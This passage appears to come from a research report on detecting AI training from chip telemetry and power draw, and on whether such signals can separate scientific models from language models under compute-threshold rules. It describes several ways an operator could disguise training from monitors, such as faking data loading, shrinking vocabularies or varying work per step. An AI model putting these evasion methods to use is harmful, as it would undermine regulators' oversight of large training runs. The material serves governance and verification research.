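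More recent developers have partly overcome this limit by collecting more sequences. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, released ESMC in May 2026 after training it on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, three times as many as Cheng and colleagues had. At 300 amino acids per sequence, that is about 840 billion tokens, and the total of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP would mean roughly eight passes over the data. ESMC also suggests that developers don't always respond to more data by training a much larger model. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the ESMFold2 system, built on the six-billion-parameter version of ESMC, matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 at predicting structures. Training ESMC took less than a quarter of the compute used for the largest ESM3.

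DNA is the most plentiful of the three kinds of data. Evo 2 and EDEN each had more than nine trillion letters to learn from, almost 50 times the protein set that Cheng and colleagues assembled. Epoch AI found that GenBank, the main American DNA database, grew by 31% between 2022 and 2023, compared with 20% for a large collection of environmental protein sequences and 6.5% for experimentally determined protein structures. These rates are all far below the growth in compute of 3.7 times a year, which cannot continue for long unless developers repeat data, build larger models for the same data or find new data sources.

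Basecamp is trying the last of these. It trained EDEN on DNA from more than a million newly discovered species, gathered at over 150 sites in 28 countries. pharmaphorum's *Basecamp lifts veil on Trillion Gene Atlas genomics push* reports that the company now plans to spend two years building a collection orders of magnitude larger than the public databases, with computing from Nvidia. If that succeeds, the first science model to cross 10²⁵ FLOP will probably be a genome model. The exemption for specialised models would then be tested in biology, the one field where many of its critics want stricter rules.

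## What published training detectors have been tested on

A regulator can learn from the chips that a large genome model is being trained only if a detector recognises the job as training. The three detectors that researchers described in 2026 would probably do so, but their developers name no weather, protein or materials model among the training jobs they tested. Their ability to detect the training of science models is therefore inferred from tests on other kinds of model.

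### Three places to measure

Rahman and Tajdari took their nine readings from inside the chip. They recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 hours of chip time, on nine models of Nvidia GPU ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. No run used more than eight chips. On runs not used to build it, their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

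Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, outside the chip, where the operator's software can't alter the readings. They made five-second recordings, sampling the signal ten million times a second. Their classifier sorted 930 recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for labelling every recording "training". Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, because nearly all of the useful signal lies at low frequencies.

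Fitting a probe to every chip in a data centre would be a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined what could be detected from a single meter on the building's power supply. The researchers had no power recordings from a real facility, so they simulated them. In each simulation, one job took 90% of the computing power, and the detector had to classify that job as training or inference.

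The method detects training by a regular cycle in power use. When many chips train one model, they all compute and then all exchange gradients, so power rises and falls once per step. In the simulation, this happens about once a second, and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Inference has no such cycle because users' requests start and finish at irregular times.

A real run's rhythm drifts, for example when one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. The software therefore cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strong each frequency is in each frame, and looks for the best slowly changing path through the frames:

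score = average over frames of (log of the chosen frequency's relative strength − penalty for moving from the previous frame's frequency)

The penalty stops the path from jumping between random peaks. When the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training recordings and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm didn't drift, but only 59% when it drifted slightly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

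Deliberate disguise makes all three detectors less reliable, though it usually also makes the training slower or less efficient.

Some other ways of getting evidence from a chip do not detect training. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) measure how long a chip takes to solve test puzzles, which indicates how busy it is but not what kind of work it is doing.

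### The test workloads

| Detector | Training | Inference | Non-AI work | Weather, protein or materials training named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 867 runs, 421 of them in disguise: image classifiers, GPT-2, BERT, language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters | 352 runs: mostly language models, some image and speech models | 185 runs: Fourier transforms, n-body simulations, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips | None |
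| Gargiulo and Kulp | 510 recordings: 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | 170 recordings: the same 17 models | 250 recordings: 25 workloads such as matrix multiplication, sorting and copying memory | None |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a generic training run | Simulated power of a generic language-model service | A few simulated loads | None |

Rahman and Tajdari's paper names only some of their training jobs as examples, so one of the unnamed jobs may have been a science model. They published the code for every workload. Gargiulo and Kulp list all seventeen of their AI models, which are all language models. Their reported 97% accuracy on unseen models therefore applies only to language models.

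The simulated facility runs no neural networks and instead represents a training run as a set of numbers for the length of a step, the share of the step spent computing and the power drawn in each phase. The result applies to a weather model whose power draw follows this pattern, but the simulation can't show whether any weather model's does.

Rahman and Tajdari's tests include science among the non-AI workloads. Their 65 scientific computing runs included fast Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies, and n-body simulations, which follow many particles pulling on one another. The classifier learned to treat these runs as non-AI work, which is correct and helps distinguish a climate simulation from an AI climate model being trained. FourCastNet 3's spherical convolutions also use Fourier transforms, so a model like it might look a little more like conventional science to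 the classifier than a chatbot would.

Power recordings of scientific models in training may already exist. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads*, which compares machine learning with simulation on high-performance computing (HPC) systems, cites the datasets for OpenFold, a model of protein structure, and CosmoFlow, a model for cosmology. But comparing the power draw of such jobs does not test a training detector on them.

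### The optimiser update as a sign of training

A detector has to look at how a chip's activity changes over time, because a single snapshot is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work, mostly inference, on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training.

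Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update is the clearest sign of training. In the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices, which keeps its arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. The update takes only a few operations per parameter, but the chip must read and rewrite every parameter in memory, along with the optimiser's running averages. The arithmetic units are therefore mostly idle, and power draw drops briefly. Inference lacks this dip because it has no optimiser update.

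They measured the dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal ÷ median of the signal)

which is close to 0 during steady forward and backward passes and larger when an update occurs. An idle chip also causes a dip. To exclude it, they check that more than half of the signal's power at the lowest point is below 10 kHz, since an idle chip produces mostly higher-frequency noise.

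Any model that learns by gradients needs an optimiser update, so this is good evidence that the method could extend to science models. But how visible the update is depends on the model. Its duration should be roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The smallest language model tested had 4 billion parameters and GraphCast has 36.7 million, so GraphCast's update should take less than a hundredth as long on the same chip. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that each of their five-second training recordings contained at least one complete update, but GraphCast's training averaged one about every eight seconds, so a recording of that length could easily have contained none.

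This comparison is only a rough guide, because GraphCast ran on 32 TPUs, not one H200. A longer recording would solve the second problem but not the first. Neither problem should arise for a protein model such as ESMC, whose largest version has six billion parameters, within the range of sizes that Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

GraphCast's training would also be hard to detect with the facility meter. Kimpson and colleagues search for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, or steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so a step of eight seconds is well outside their range. They note that the software could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. Slow steps aren't unique to scientific models, because step length depends on model size, batch size and the number of chips.

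### Periodic loads that are not training

The rhythm is also a less specific sign than the optimiser update. Kimpson and colleagues built three further classifiers, set them to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary inference, and gave them simulated loads that had a regular cycle but trained nothing:

- a job that goes through every step of training and then throws the update away
- a job that computes gradients and never applies them
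- a non-AI calculation with a training-like cycle
- a chip's own power controller switching up and down
- requests that reach a finished model at regular intervals

Every classifier flagged each of these loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that the meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself. They worry less about the first two loads, which an operator would have little reason to run, than about the controller and the repeating calculation, which could get an innocent facility into trouble.

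This is a serious weakness for scientific computing. A conventional climate simulation spread over many chips also alternates between computing and exchanging data, once per time step. Kimpson and colleagues did not test one, but if the simulation's rhythm fell within the search range, the meter might well flag it. A supercomputing centre could then produce false positives from its simulations as well as out-of-scope detections from its science models, and the meter would not help tell them apart.

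Better software could not distinguish two loads that produced the same power pattern, because any detector working only from the power recording would flag both equally often. Likewise, no analysis of power could tell the training of a weather model from that of a language model if both drew power in the same pattern. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power alone puts only a loose limit on the amount of computation, so a meter would not settle whether a run had crossed a compute threshold either.

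### Why a science model would probably be recognised

The best experimental support comes from a test in which Rahman and Tajdari held out one undisguised workload at a time, trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the one held out. It was right 97.6% of the time on average. A science model would likewise be new to the detector. The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, scoring at least 99.4% on each GPU model when trained only on data from the other eight.

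These figures are averages over the workloads that Rahman and Tajdari chose, and most of the training they name involves language models. A detector could average 97.6% and still fail completely on one unusual job. It is somewhat reassuring that the same detector handles both language models and image classifiers, which differ in design and data.

Detectors seem more likely to recognise protein language models than any other science models. BERT, one of the models in the tests, is a transformer that Google trained to fill in hidden words, and the protein model ESM2 is a transformer trained to fill in hidden amino acids. The chip processes both as long lists of numbers going through the same kinds of layer, so it would be surprising if a detector recognised one and missed the other.

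Detection is less certain for graph networks and other weather models. Rahman and Tajdari's detector first checks whether a job is machine learning and, if so, whether it is training. The first stage relies heavily on peak memory use, power draw and how steadily the chip's matrix units are working. GraphCast's chips probably ran at about 5% of their peak speed. The first stage might reject a job like that, so the second would never check whether it was training.

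The tests also used far fewer chips than the largest science models, which trained on hundreds or more. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. That seems likely, and it should apply to a science model spread over many chips as much as to a language model.

If a detector failed to detect a science model's training run, it would not matter under a rule that exempted all science models, but it would leave a gap in enforcing a rule that counted every large run. It would also leave a gap in enforcing a stricter tier for biology if the missed run were training a genome model.

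Testing the classifier on scientific models would not be expensive. Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 hours of chip time for all their experiments, and they have invited other researchers to try new workloads against the classifier. Someone with a few rented GPUs could train small weather, protein and materials models and check how it classifies each run.

### Telling one kind of network from another

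The closest published evidence on finer distinctions is four years old. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released readings from 3,430 labelled training jobs on a university computing cluster and invited others to identify the network each job was training. The 26 classes covered image networks, two language models and four kinds of graph network. Several classes differed only in size, including nine versions of the image network U-Net.

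For each chip, they tracked seven measurements for about a minute, including power draw, memory in use and temperature. Their best classifier was again a random forest. Its inputs were 28 numbers calculated from these measurements, describing how much each one varied and how each pair varied together. It identified the right class 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job, but only 82% of the time when it was the first minute, possibly because loading and preparing data looks much the same whatever the network.

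Two of the graph networks, SchNet and DimeNet, are designed to predict the properties of molecules, which makes them the closest thing to science models in any of these tests. However, Tang and colleagues do not state what data the networks were trained on. The four graph networks account for only 131 jobs, under 4% of the total, including 39 for SchNet and 33 for DimeNet. The paper gives no separate accuracy for any family, so the 93% figure is very weak evidence of how well the classifier recognised graph networks.

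The 93% may also be too high. Each job contributed about five recordings on average, because many ran on several chips, and Tang and colleagues do not report keeping each job's recordings together when splitting the data into training and test sets. A test recording could therefore have had a near-copy in the training set. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this by keeping all the windows from one run in the same set, and Gargiulo and Kulp did so by keeping all the recordings from one model together.

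Even with that reservation, the result indicates that chip readings carry some information about a network's design, as well as whether a job is training. But the design does not identify the subject matter, since U-Nets can segment medical scans or generate pictures, and transformers can learn from text, proteins or weather records. The classifier also had to choose one of 26 known labels, so it would have assigned one of them to a new kind of network.

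### Recognising supercomputer programs by their power draw

Researchers who run supercomputers have tried to identify conventional programs in a similar way, usually to save energy or catch misuse such as cryptocurrency mining. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the current drawn by one rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The machines used ordinary processors, not GPUs, and ran standard test programs that imitate scientific software.

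When programs ran one at a time, a random forest identified three of them perfectly, including GTC, which simulates plasma. It did much worse on programs that draw a nearly constant current. It identified only 3% of the samples from one of these, CG, often confusing it with another program in this group. When several programs shared the rack, accuracy fell for most of them, though those that used the most power remained easy to recognise.

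A classifier of this kind can identify only the programs in its training examples. This limitation matters more for identifying an unknown job than for checking whether a run matches the recorded signature of the program its operator declared. Other projects have partly relaxed it. In *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, Granados, Probst and colleagues split each recording into phases and matched every phase to known software, so they could recognise familiar parts in a new combination. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* describes an open-set classifier, which can label a job as unlike any in its training examples.

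*Minos* (2026) groups GPU jobs, without using labels, by how often and how far their power spikes relative to the chip's rated limit. This is useful for planning a power supply, but two jobs on unrelated subjects would be put in the same group if their spikes were similar.

Only one of these studies deals directly with the subject of a job. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) combines the Frontier supercomputer's scheduling records with the power draw of its GPUs, logged every 15 seconds. Jobs within one scientific field had similar power patterns, which weakly suggests that power draw might reveal something about a job's subject. However, the analysis began with jobs whose field was known. A regulator would have to infer the field from the power pattern, and two fields can share a pattern.

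## Measurable differences between science training and language-model training

Nobody appears to have published a classifier that sorts training runs by subject. Such a classifier could work only if training models on different subjects made the chips behave differently, and papers on how developers train these models give some idea of where to look. The table covers seven possible signs for a language model with billions of parameters and for three kinds of science model. Most entries are inferred or calculated, not measured. The entries for materials networks are the least certain because they are inferred mainly from how such networks work.

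| Sign | Language model | Grid-based weather model | Graph network for materials | Protein transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of memory | Parameters and the data for updating them | Activations | Activations | Same as a language model of its size |
| Optimiser update on one chip | Tens of milliseconds | Under 5 milliseconds | Under 10 milliseconds | Same as a language model of its size |
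| Traffic between chips | Large exchanges of gradients | Smaller gradients, frequent swaps of map data | Smaller gradients | Same as a language model of its size |
| Reading of training data, per chip | Kilobytes a second | Up to about 100 megabytes a second | Under 30 megabytes a second | Kilobytes a second |
| Number format | 16-bit, sometimes 8-bit | Mostly 16-bit | Often 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Step time | Steady | Steady, but changes between stages | Varies with the structures | Steady |
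| Largest known runs | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | About 10²³ FLOP | No reliable total | Just over 10²⁴ FLOP |

### Memory

During training, most of a chip's memory holds the parameters, the data used to update them, and activations, which are intermediate results kept from the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. With Adam, the chip usually stores four numbers per parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages computed from past gradients. At 32 bits each, these take 16 bytes per parameter.

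A language model with 14 billion parameters needs 224 GB for the parameters and their update data. Its activations for a passage of 4,000 tokens might take 2 to 30 GB, depending on how many of them the developer stores.

In weather models, by contrast, activations take more memory than parameters. FourCastNet 3 has 711 million parameters, which take about 11 GB with their update data. Bonev and colleagues could not fit the model on one 80 GB chip during training, even for a single forecast, so the activations must have needed at least six times as much memory as the parameters and their update data. They divided the map among 4 chips when the model forecast one step ahead, 8 chips for four steps and 16 for eight, although the number of parameters stayed the same.

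A graph network for materials probably resembles the weather model. It stores a list of numbers for every link between neighbouring atoms and applies the same fairly small set of parameters to every list.

This difference is large but hard to observe. The counter that Rahman and Tajdari read shows only the total memory in use, and training software tends to reserve memory in large blocks and keep it, so the total stays flat as activations are stored and discarded. Developers can also change the share of memory that activations take up. GraphCast's team used gradient checkpointing, in which the chip discards most activations and recalculates them during the backward pass. Hatanpää and colleagues put this recalculation at about a third of the total computation.

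### The length of the optimiser update

If the speed of a chip's memory limits the optimiser update, as Gargiulo and Kulp expect, its length should depend on the number of parameters. The figures below are a calculation, not a measurement, and they rest on four assumptions:

- Each update reads four 32-bit numbers per parameter and writes three back, which moves 28 bytes.
- The chip moves 4.8 trillion bytes a second to and from memory, and nothing else slows it down.
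- One chip updates every parameter.
- The chips exchange gradients as 32-bit numbers, or 4 bytes per parameter.

The time is then

update time = parameters × 28 bytes ÷ 4.8 trillion bytes per second.

| Model | Parameters | Update time | Gradients to exchange per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (weather) | 37 million | 0.22 milliseconds | 0.15 GB |
| FourCastNet 3 (weather) | 711 million | 4.1 milliseconds | 2.8 GB |
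| UMA (materials) | 1.4 billion | 8.2 milliseconds | 5.6 GB |
| ESMC 6B (protein) | 6 billion | 35 milliseconds | 24 GB |
| Language model | 14 billion | 82 milliseconds | 56 GB |

The 14-billion-parameter language model has 378 times as many parameters as GraphCast, so its update takes 378 times as long and its chips exchange 378 times as much gradient data. Gargiulo and Kulp looked for the update in 20-millisecond averages. GraphCast's update would last about 0.22 milliseconds, or about 1% of that window, and could lower the average by at most 1%, whereas the language model's would fill four windows. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes about 2,000 samples in 0.22 milliseconds, so it could in principle detect GraphCast's update, but they would need a finer measure than the 20-millisecond average.

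The real gap on one chip is probably smaller, because a chip needs a little time to start each operation, and this fixed delay matters far more in an update that should take a fifth of a millisecond. The language model's 224 GB also wouldn't fit in an H200's 141 GB of memory. A developer could use several chips or shorter number formats, which would speed up both updates equally.

Training on several chips is a bigger problem for this sign. Many developers give each chip only a share of the parameters to update, and Hatanpää and colleagues did something similar for AERIS. If 378 chips split the language model's updates this way, each would update 37 million parameters and finish the update as quickly as a single chip training GraphCast. The chips would still need to exchange gradients and updated parameters, so the run as a whole would pause longer than GraphCast's, but the length of the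 pause would depend on the network as well as the model.

Fine-tuning can also shorten the update. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. On a single chip, a 14-billion-parameter chatbot with 37 million added parameters would have an update about as short as GraphCast's. A short update is therefore poor evidence that a model is scientific. A long update is better evidence that a model has billions of parameters, but it may still be a protein or weather model.

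### Traffic between chips

In a common method of combining gradients, each chip sends about twice the amount in the table at every step, which is 112 GB for the language model and 0.3 GB for GraphCast. A network meter could easily distinguish these volumes if the step times were similar.

The pattern of communication between chips also differs. FourCastNet 3 treats the atmosphere as a sphere, and some of its calculations need a whole circle of latitude or a whole line of longitude in one place. Bonev and colleagues divided the map among several chips, so the chips had to keep swapping pieces of it. One conversion between the map and the model's wave-like representation of it takes four rounds of swaps. Going by the published layer sizes, each chip sends tens of megabytes per round, with dozens of rounds per step.

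Chips swap data with one another when training some language models as well as weather models, so frequent swaps may not distinguish the two. Chips training a dense language model mostly add up numbers across the group, but those training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, also swap data. So do chips that divide a long text among themselves.

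A detector may also miss the swaps. Bonev and colleagues recommend placing the chips that swap map data as close together as possible, where they can use fast direct links, and leaving the slower network for other traffic. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings include traffic over PCIe, which connects a chip to the rest of its machine, but not traffic over those direct links.

Chips training a materials network have less need to exchange anything except gradients, because a typical structure has few enough atoms to fit on one chip. The traffic between them would therefore resemble that of a small language model in training.

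### Reading training data

The rate at which chips read training data is probably the best of the seven signs for identifying weather-model training, because it comes from the data itself. One snapshot for FourCastNet 3 holds 72 variables at 1,038,240 points, or about 300 MB in 32-bit numbers. In the main stage of training, each chip needed a quarter of an input snapshot and a quarter of the correct answer every 1.34 seconds, which is about 112 MB a second.

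Training a language model requires far less data per second. By the parameter formula, an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed processes about 3,500 tokens a second when it trains a 14-billion-parameter model. At 4 bytes per token, that is 14 kilobytes a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the weather model's rate. A protein model the size of ESMC 6B would take in about 33 kilobytes a second.

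For materials, only a rough upper limit on the data rate is possible. Each atom needs about seven numbers for its element, three coordinates and three force components. If UMA applied each of the 50 million parameters it uses for a structure only once per atom, an H100 at the same utilisation would take in nearly 30 MB a second. The true rate is probably much lower, because UMA reuses many of those parameters for every link between atoms.

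A high rate of data loading doesn't prove that a model is scientific, since developers of image and video generators also feed their chips large files. PCIe traffic is a poor measure of this rate. FourCastNet 3 has 2.8 GB of gradients to exchange in each step, and if much of that crossed the same connection, it could obscure the 0.15 GB of weather data. A meter on the storage system would give a clearer reading, unless the operator had already copied the data into the machines' own memory.

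A dishonest operator could also fake this sign at very little cost by loading weather records at 100 MB a second and discarding them while secretly training a language model.

The pattern reverses when developers save a copy of the model to storage, which they do regularly in case the run crashes. A copy that includes Adam's running averages takes about 170 GB for the 14-billion-parameter model and under half a gigabyte for GraphCast. A monitor could estimate the number of parameters from the size of these writes, but not what the model is about.

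### Number format and power

Chips do arithmetic much faster in short number formats, so most developers of large models use 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers where small errors would build up. Bonev and colleagues did this for FourCastNet 3, as did Hatanpää and colleagues for AERIS. Some language-model developers have used 8-bit numbers. Materials networks are the most likely to use 32-bit numbers throughout, because they predict small differences in energy. None of the nine telemetry readings includes the number format, so an observer would have to infer it from power and speed.

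Average power may show how well a model suits the hardware. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) describes repeated training of the original FourCastNet. Going from 16 chips to 64 made training only about 2.6 times as fast and raised the total from 651 chip-hours and 136 kilowatt-hours to 1,034 chip-hours and 195 kilowatt-hours. Average power was therefore 209 watts per chip with 16 chips and 189 watts with 64, while an A100 can draw 400. The chips probably spent much of their time waiting. However, a badly organised language-model run would also draw little power.

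*Minos* gives an example of power use not matching a model's subject. On AMD chips, training the language model LLaMA2-7B fell into the same power class as DeePMD, a neural network for molecular dynamics, and OpenFold, which was predicting protein structures. Measurements of arithmetic and memory use on Nvidia chips did separate LLaMA2, which used memory heavily, from OpenFold, which did mostly arithmetic. But two versions of DeePMD fell into different classes, although both modeled molecules.

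### Step time

A language model's training steps are regular because developers usually pack text into batches of equal length. The training steps of grid-based weather models should be at least as regular, since every snapshot has the same number of points.

The length of a training step does not show whether a model is being trained on scientific data or language. FourCastNet 3's main stage ran at 0.75 steps a second, or about 1.3 seconds per step, which is within the range of 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second that Kimpson and colleagues assume for large AI models in general. Its published training times imply steps of about 11 seconds in the second stage and 7 in the third, when the model forecast further ahead on fewer chips. In the AERIS speed record, each step processed 1,960 samples at 50 samples a second, so it took about 39 seconds.

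Changes in the time per training step between stages might be a better sign, but an observer who saw only a jump could not be sure whether the developer was training a weather model or a language model. Weather-model developers often start with forecasts one time step ahead and then lengthen them, which makes each training step take longer from those points in the run. Language-model developers cause a similar jump when they move from short texts to long ones.

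Materials networks should have the most irregular steps, because some structures have many more atoms and links than others. Averaging over many structures reduces this variation. If the standard deviation of the work per structure equals the mean, the work of a chip that handles 100 structures per step will vary by only about 10%. However, every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Developers can also sort structures into batches of similar size.

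*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) offers suitable measures of how evenly a job spreads its work among chips and how steady the job is over time. Uneven steps could also hide training. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, varying the amount of work per step concealed training best, and the most extreme variation hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings. A power meter might therefore miss part of a materials run with very uneven batches, even if no one meant to hide it.

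How steady a chip's activity and power draw are seems to reveal something about the network. Variation in how busy the chip was and variation in its power draw were two of the three most useful inputs to one classifier that Tang and colleagues built. It isn't clear how much of that came from the network and how much from the way each program loaded its data.

### Total scale

For now, a training run well above 10²⁵ FLOP is very probably for a general-purpose model, but one below about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be for either a general-purpose or a scientific model. Scale is hard to fake, because an operator can make a large run look small only by hiding chips or computing time.

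### Protein models and the same transformer

The signs that distinguish weather-model training from language-model training mostly fail for protein models, because developers use the same transformers and training tasks for proteins as for text. For example, users load Biohub's ESMC 6B with the same general-purpose software class as text models that fill in hidden words.

If two training runs use the same network, batch sizes and vocabulary size, the chips carry out practically the same operations whether the tokens stand for amino acids or words. Memory use, traffic, number format and step time would all match, so a classifier with only those signals could not tell the runs apart.

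In practice, language models have much larger vocabularies than protein models, and this difference leaves one physical trace. At the end of each forward pass, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers representing each token it processes, the final layer has about 524 million parameters and accounts for roughly 7% of the arithmetic. A protein model's vocabulary has only 20 amino acids and a handful of special symbols, so its final layer accounts for almost none. A fast probe might be able to detect the language model's extra computation at the end of each forward pass.

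The final layer's share of computation would be a fragile sign of language-model training. In a model with 70 billion parameters that represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, that share falls to about 1.5%. Large runs also often split layers across chips, so only the chips holding the last layer would do this work. A developer could also shrink the layer by training a language model on single characters, with a vocabulary of a few hundred symbols. This makes texts several times longer in tokens and wastes computation, but an operator hiding a run might accept that.

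The balance between model size and data is another possible clue, but it reveals little about any one run because developers' choices vary so much. Cheng and colleagues found that with ten times the compute, a protein model that fills in hidden amino acids should be six times as large and train on 70% more data, while one that predicts the next amino acid should be four times as large and train on three times as much data. At 10²³ FLOP, well past the range they tested, their formulas give about 44 billion parameters for the first task and 25 billion for the second. Biohub used more than twice that compute on a model with only 6 billion parameters.

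Genome models that use transformers are also hard to tell from language models, because a DNA sequence is a string of tokens too. Hardware evidence about what a model is being trained on is therefore weakest in biology, where a stricter rule would need it most.

### Weather models built like language models

Weather models are easier to recognise, but some are losing their distinguishing features. AERIS is a transformer that uses several components from Meta's Llama 3 language models. Hatanpää and colleagues tested versions with 1.3 to 80 billion parameters. The smallest ran at 22% of the chips' peak speed and the 40-billion-parameter version at 38%, which is within the usual range for large language models.

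Its memory use also looks less distinctive. One layer's output for a single snapshot takes about 12.7 GB in 16-bit numbers, but in the largest test Hatanpää and colleagues spread it over 432 half-chips, so each held 29 MB. They divided the parameters less finely. By the published design, each half-chip holds around 2.2 billion parameters, which take about 9 GB of its 64 GB of memory in 32-bit numbers. Activations still matter because each half-chip stores many layers' worth of them, but parameters are no longer a minor share of memory.

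The optimiser update also takes longer. The reported speeds imply that about 3.5 seconds of each 39-second step (9%) went mainly on the update and on combining gradients. GraphCast's update on one chip takes a calculated 0.2 milliseconds.

Traffic between chips has also become more similar in the two kinds of training. The weather model ORBIT was trained with two language-model techniques. One is a popular method that divides parameters among all the chips and fetches them when needed, though Bonev and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit scientific models well. For AERIS, Hatanpää and colleagues used a method from DeepSpeed, a general library for training large models, in which chips swap data before and after each attention layer.

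The data rate is the most reliable of these differences. Each AERIS token is a point on the map with 70 weather variables, and training uses both their current and later values. That is about 140 numbers per token, compared with one for text, so AERIS takes in roughly 140 times as much data as a language model processing tokens at the same speed.

Even this difference is getting harder to detect. The 40-billion-parameter version does so much arithmetic on each snapshot that each chip took in an average of about half a megabyte of data a second, compared with 112 megabytes for FourCastNet 3. Hatanpää and colleagues also arranged the chips in 20 stages, and only the first and last stages load data. An inspector who put meters on a few randomly chosen chips could easily miss all the chips that do.

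### Sorting 200 flagged runs

Suppose someone nevertheless built a subject classifier that was right 95% of the time for both kinds of model. A detector flags 200 training runs, 20 for general-purpose models and 180 for science models.

| Actual kind | Filed as general-purpose | Filed as science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Science | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| All | 28 | 172 | 200 |

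The classifier labels 28 of the 200 runs as general-purpose, but nine of these, almost a third, are science runs. This error rate would be tolerable if the label led to a request for more information, since inspectors would look into 28 cases instead of 200, but much less so if it triggered an automatic shutdown. One of the 172 runs labeled as science is general-purpose. That error may matter most, because an operator with something to hide has the strongest reason to imitate science.

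The share of exemptions granted in error depends on the mix of runs. If 180 of the runs were general-purpose and 20 were science, the classifier would label 28 as science, and nine of those would be general-purpose. Almost a third of the exempted runs would then be runs the rule was meant to cover. A high compute threshold would produce a mix like this, since nearly all the largest runs train language models.

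A classifier could also be 95% accurate overall and fail completely on one kind of model. Suppose that 20 of the 180 science runs in the original example were protein transformers, and that the classifier guessed at random on them but was right about everything else. It would make about ten mistakes in 200 runs, all of them on protein transformers, and still score 95%.

### An experiment to test these predictions

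The most informative experiment would train the same transformer separately on English text, protein sequences and DNA, keeping the model size, batches and software constant. Running it once with equal vocabulary sizes and once with the usual vocabularies would show whether the final layer reveals the subject. Researchers would also include weather models of several sizes and designs, a few graph networks for materials, and an image generator to check whether a high data rate only indicates large files.

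For every run, the researchers would record the nine telemetry readings, traffic on the direct links between chips, reads from storage, and power measured by an outside probe. They would test the classifier on models and programs entirely excluded from its training, so that it could not succeed by recognising one team's code, and report its accuracy on each pair separately. On 200 independent test runs split evenly between text and protein, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so the classifier would have to score above 57% to provide evidence that it can tell the two apart.

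Much of the material is already public, including training code for FourCastNet and the ESMC models. At Rahman and Tajdari's average of five minutes a run, 400 runs on single chips would take about 33 hours of chip time. Measuring traffic and divided updates would be harder to arrange because it requires hundreds of chips, but supercomputing centres that already train weather models could record some of their normal runs. In a final round, one team should disguise text training as weather or protein training and measure how much the disguise slows training, because a classifier that sorts undisguised runs perfectly might still fail on disguised ones, which a regulator most wants to find.

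## Checking the subject of a run through declarations, records and tests of the model

A regulator who cannot tell from the chips what a model is about can ask the operator for a declaration of what the chips are doing, then look for evidence that it is true. Suppose a detector flags 1,024 H100s as training for 38 days, and the operator declares "a weather model". At 30% utilisation, the run uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the European Commission's example of a narrow weather model. Assume the declared model resembles FourCastNet 3, with 711 million parameters and a training step every 1.3 seconds. The regulator wants to know whether the operator is actually training a language model.

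### Comparing the run with a recorded signature

Inspectors can record how much current the chips draw while doing the declared work, then watch for changes in the pattern. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings from a probe clamped to its power supply.

The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each window with 25 numbers. Kimpson then fitted an isolation forest, a model that splits the data at random and scores a window as more unusual if fewer splits separate it from the others. Kimpson trained the forest only on permitted work: a language model processing prompts, the same model generating answers, and an idle chip. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows in separate recordings of permitted work. An alarm started when three of five consecutive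 windows were above the threshold.

The forest was fitted without any examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It raised none in the 29 minutes of actual inference, though a test that short cannot rule out a rate of six an hour.

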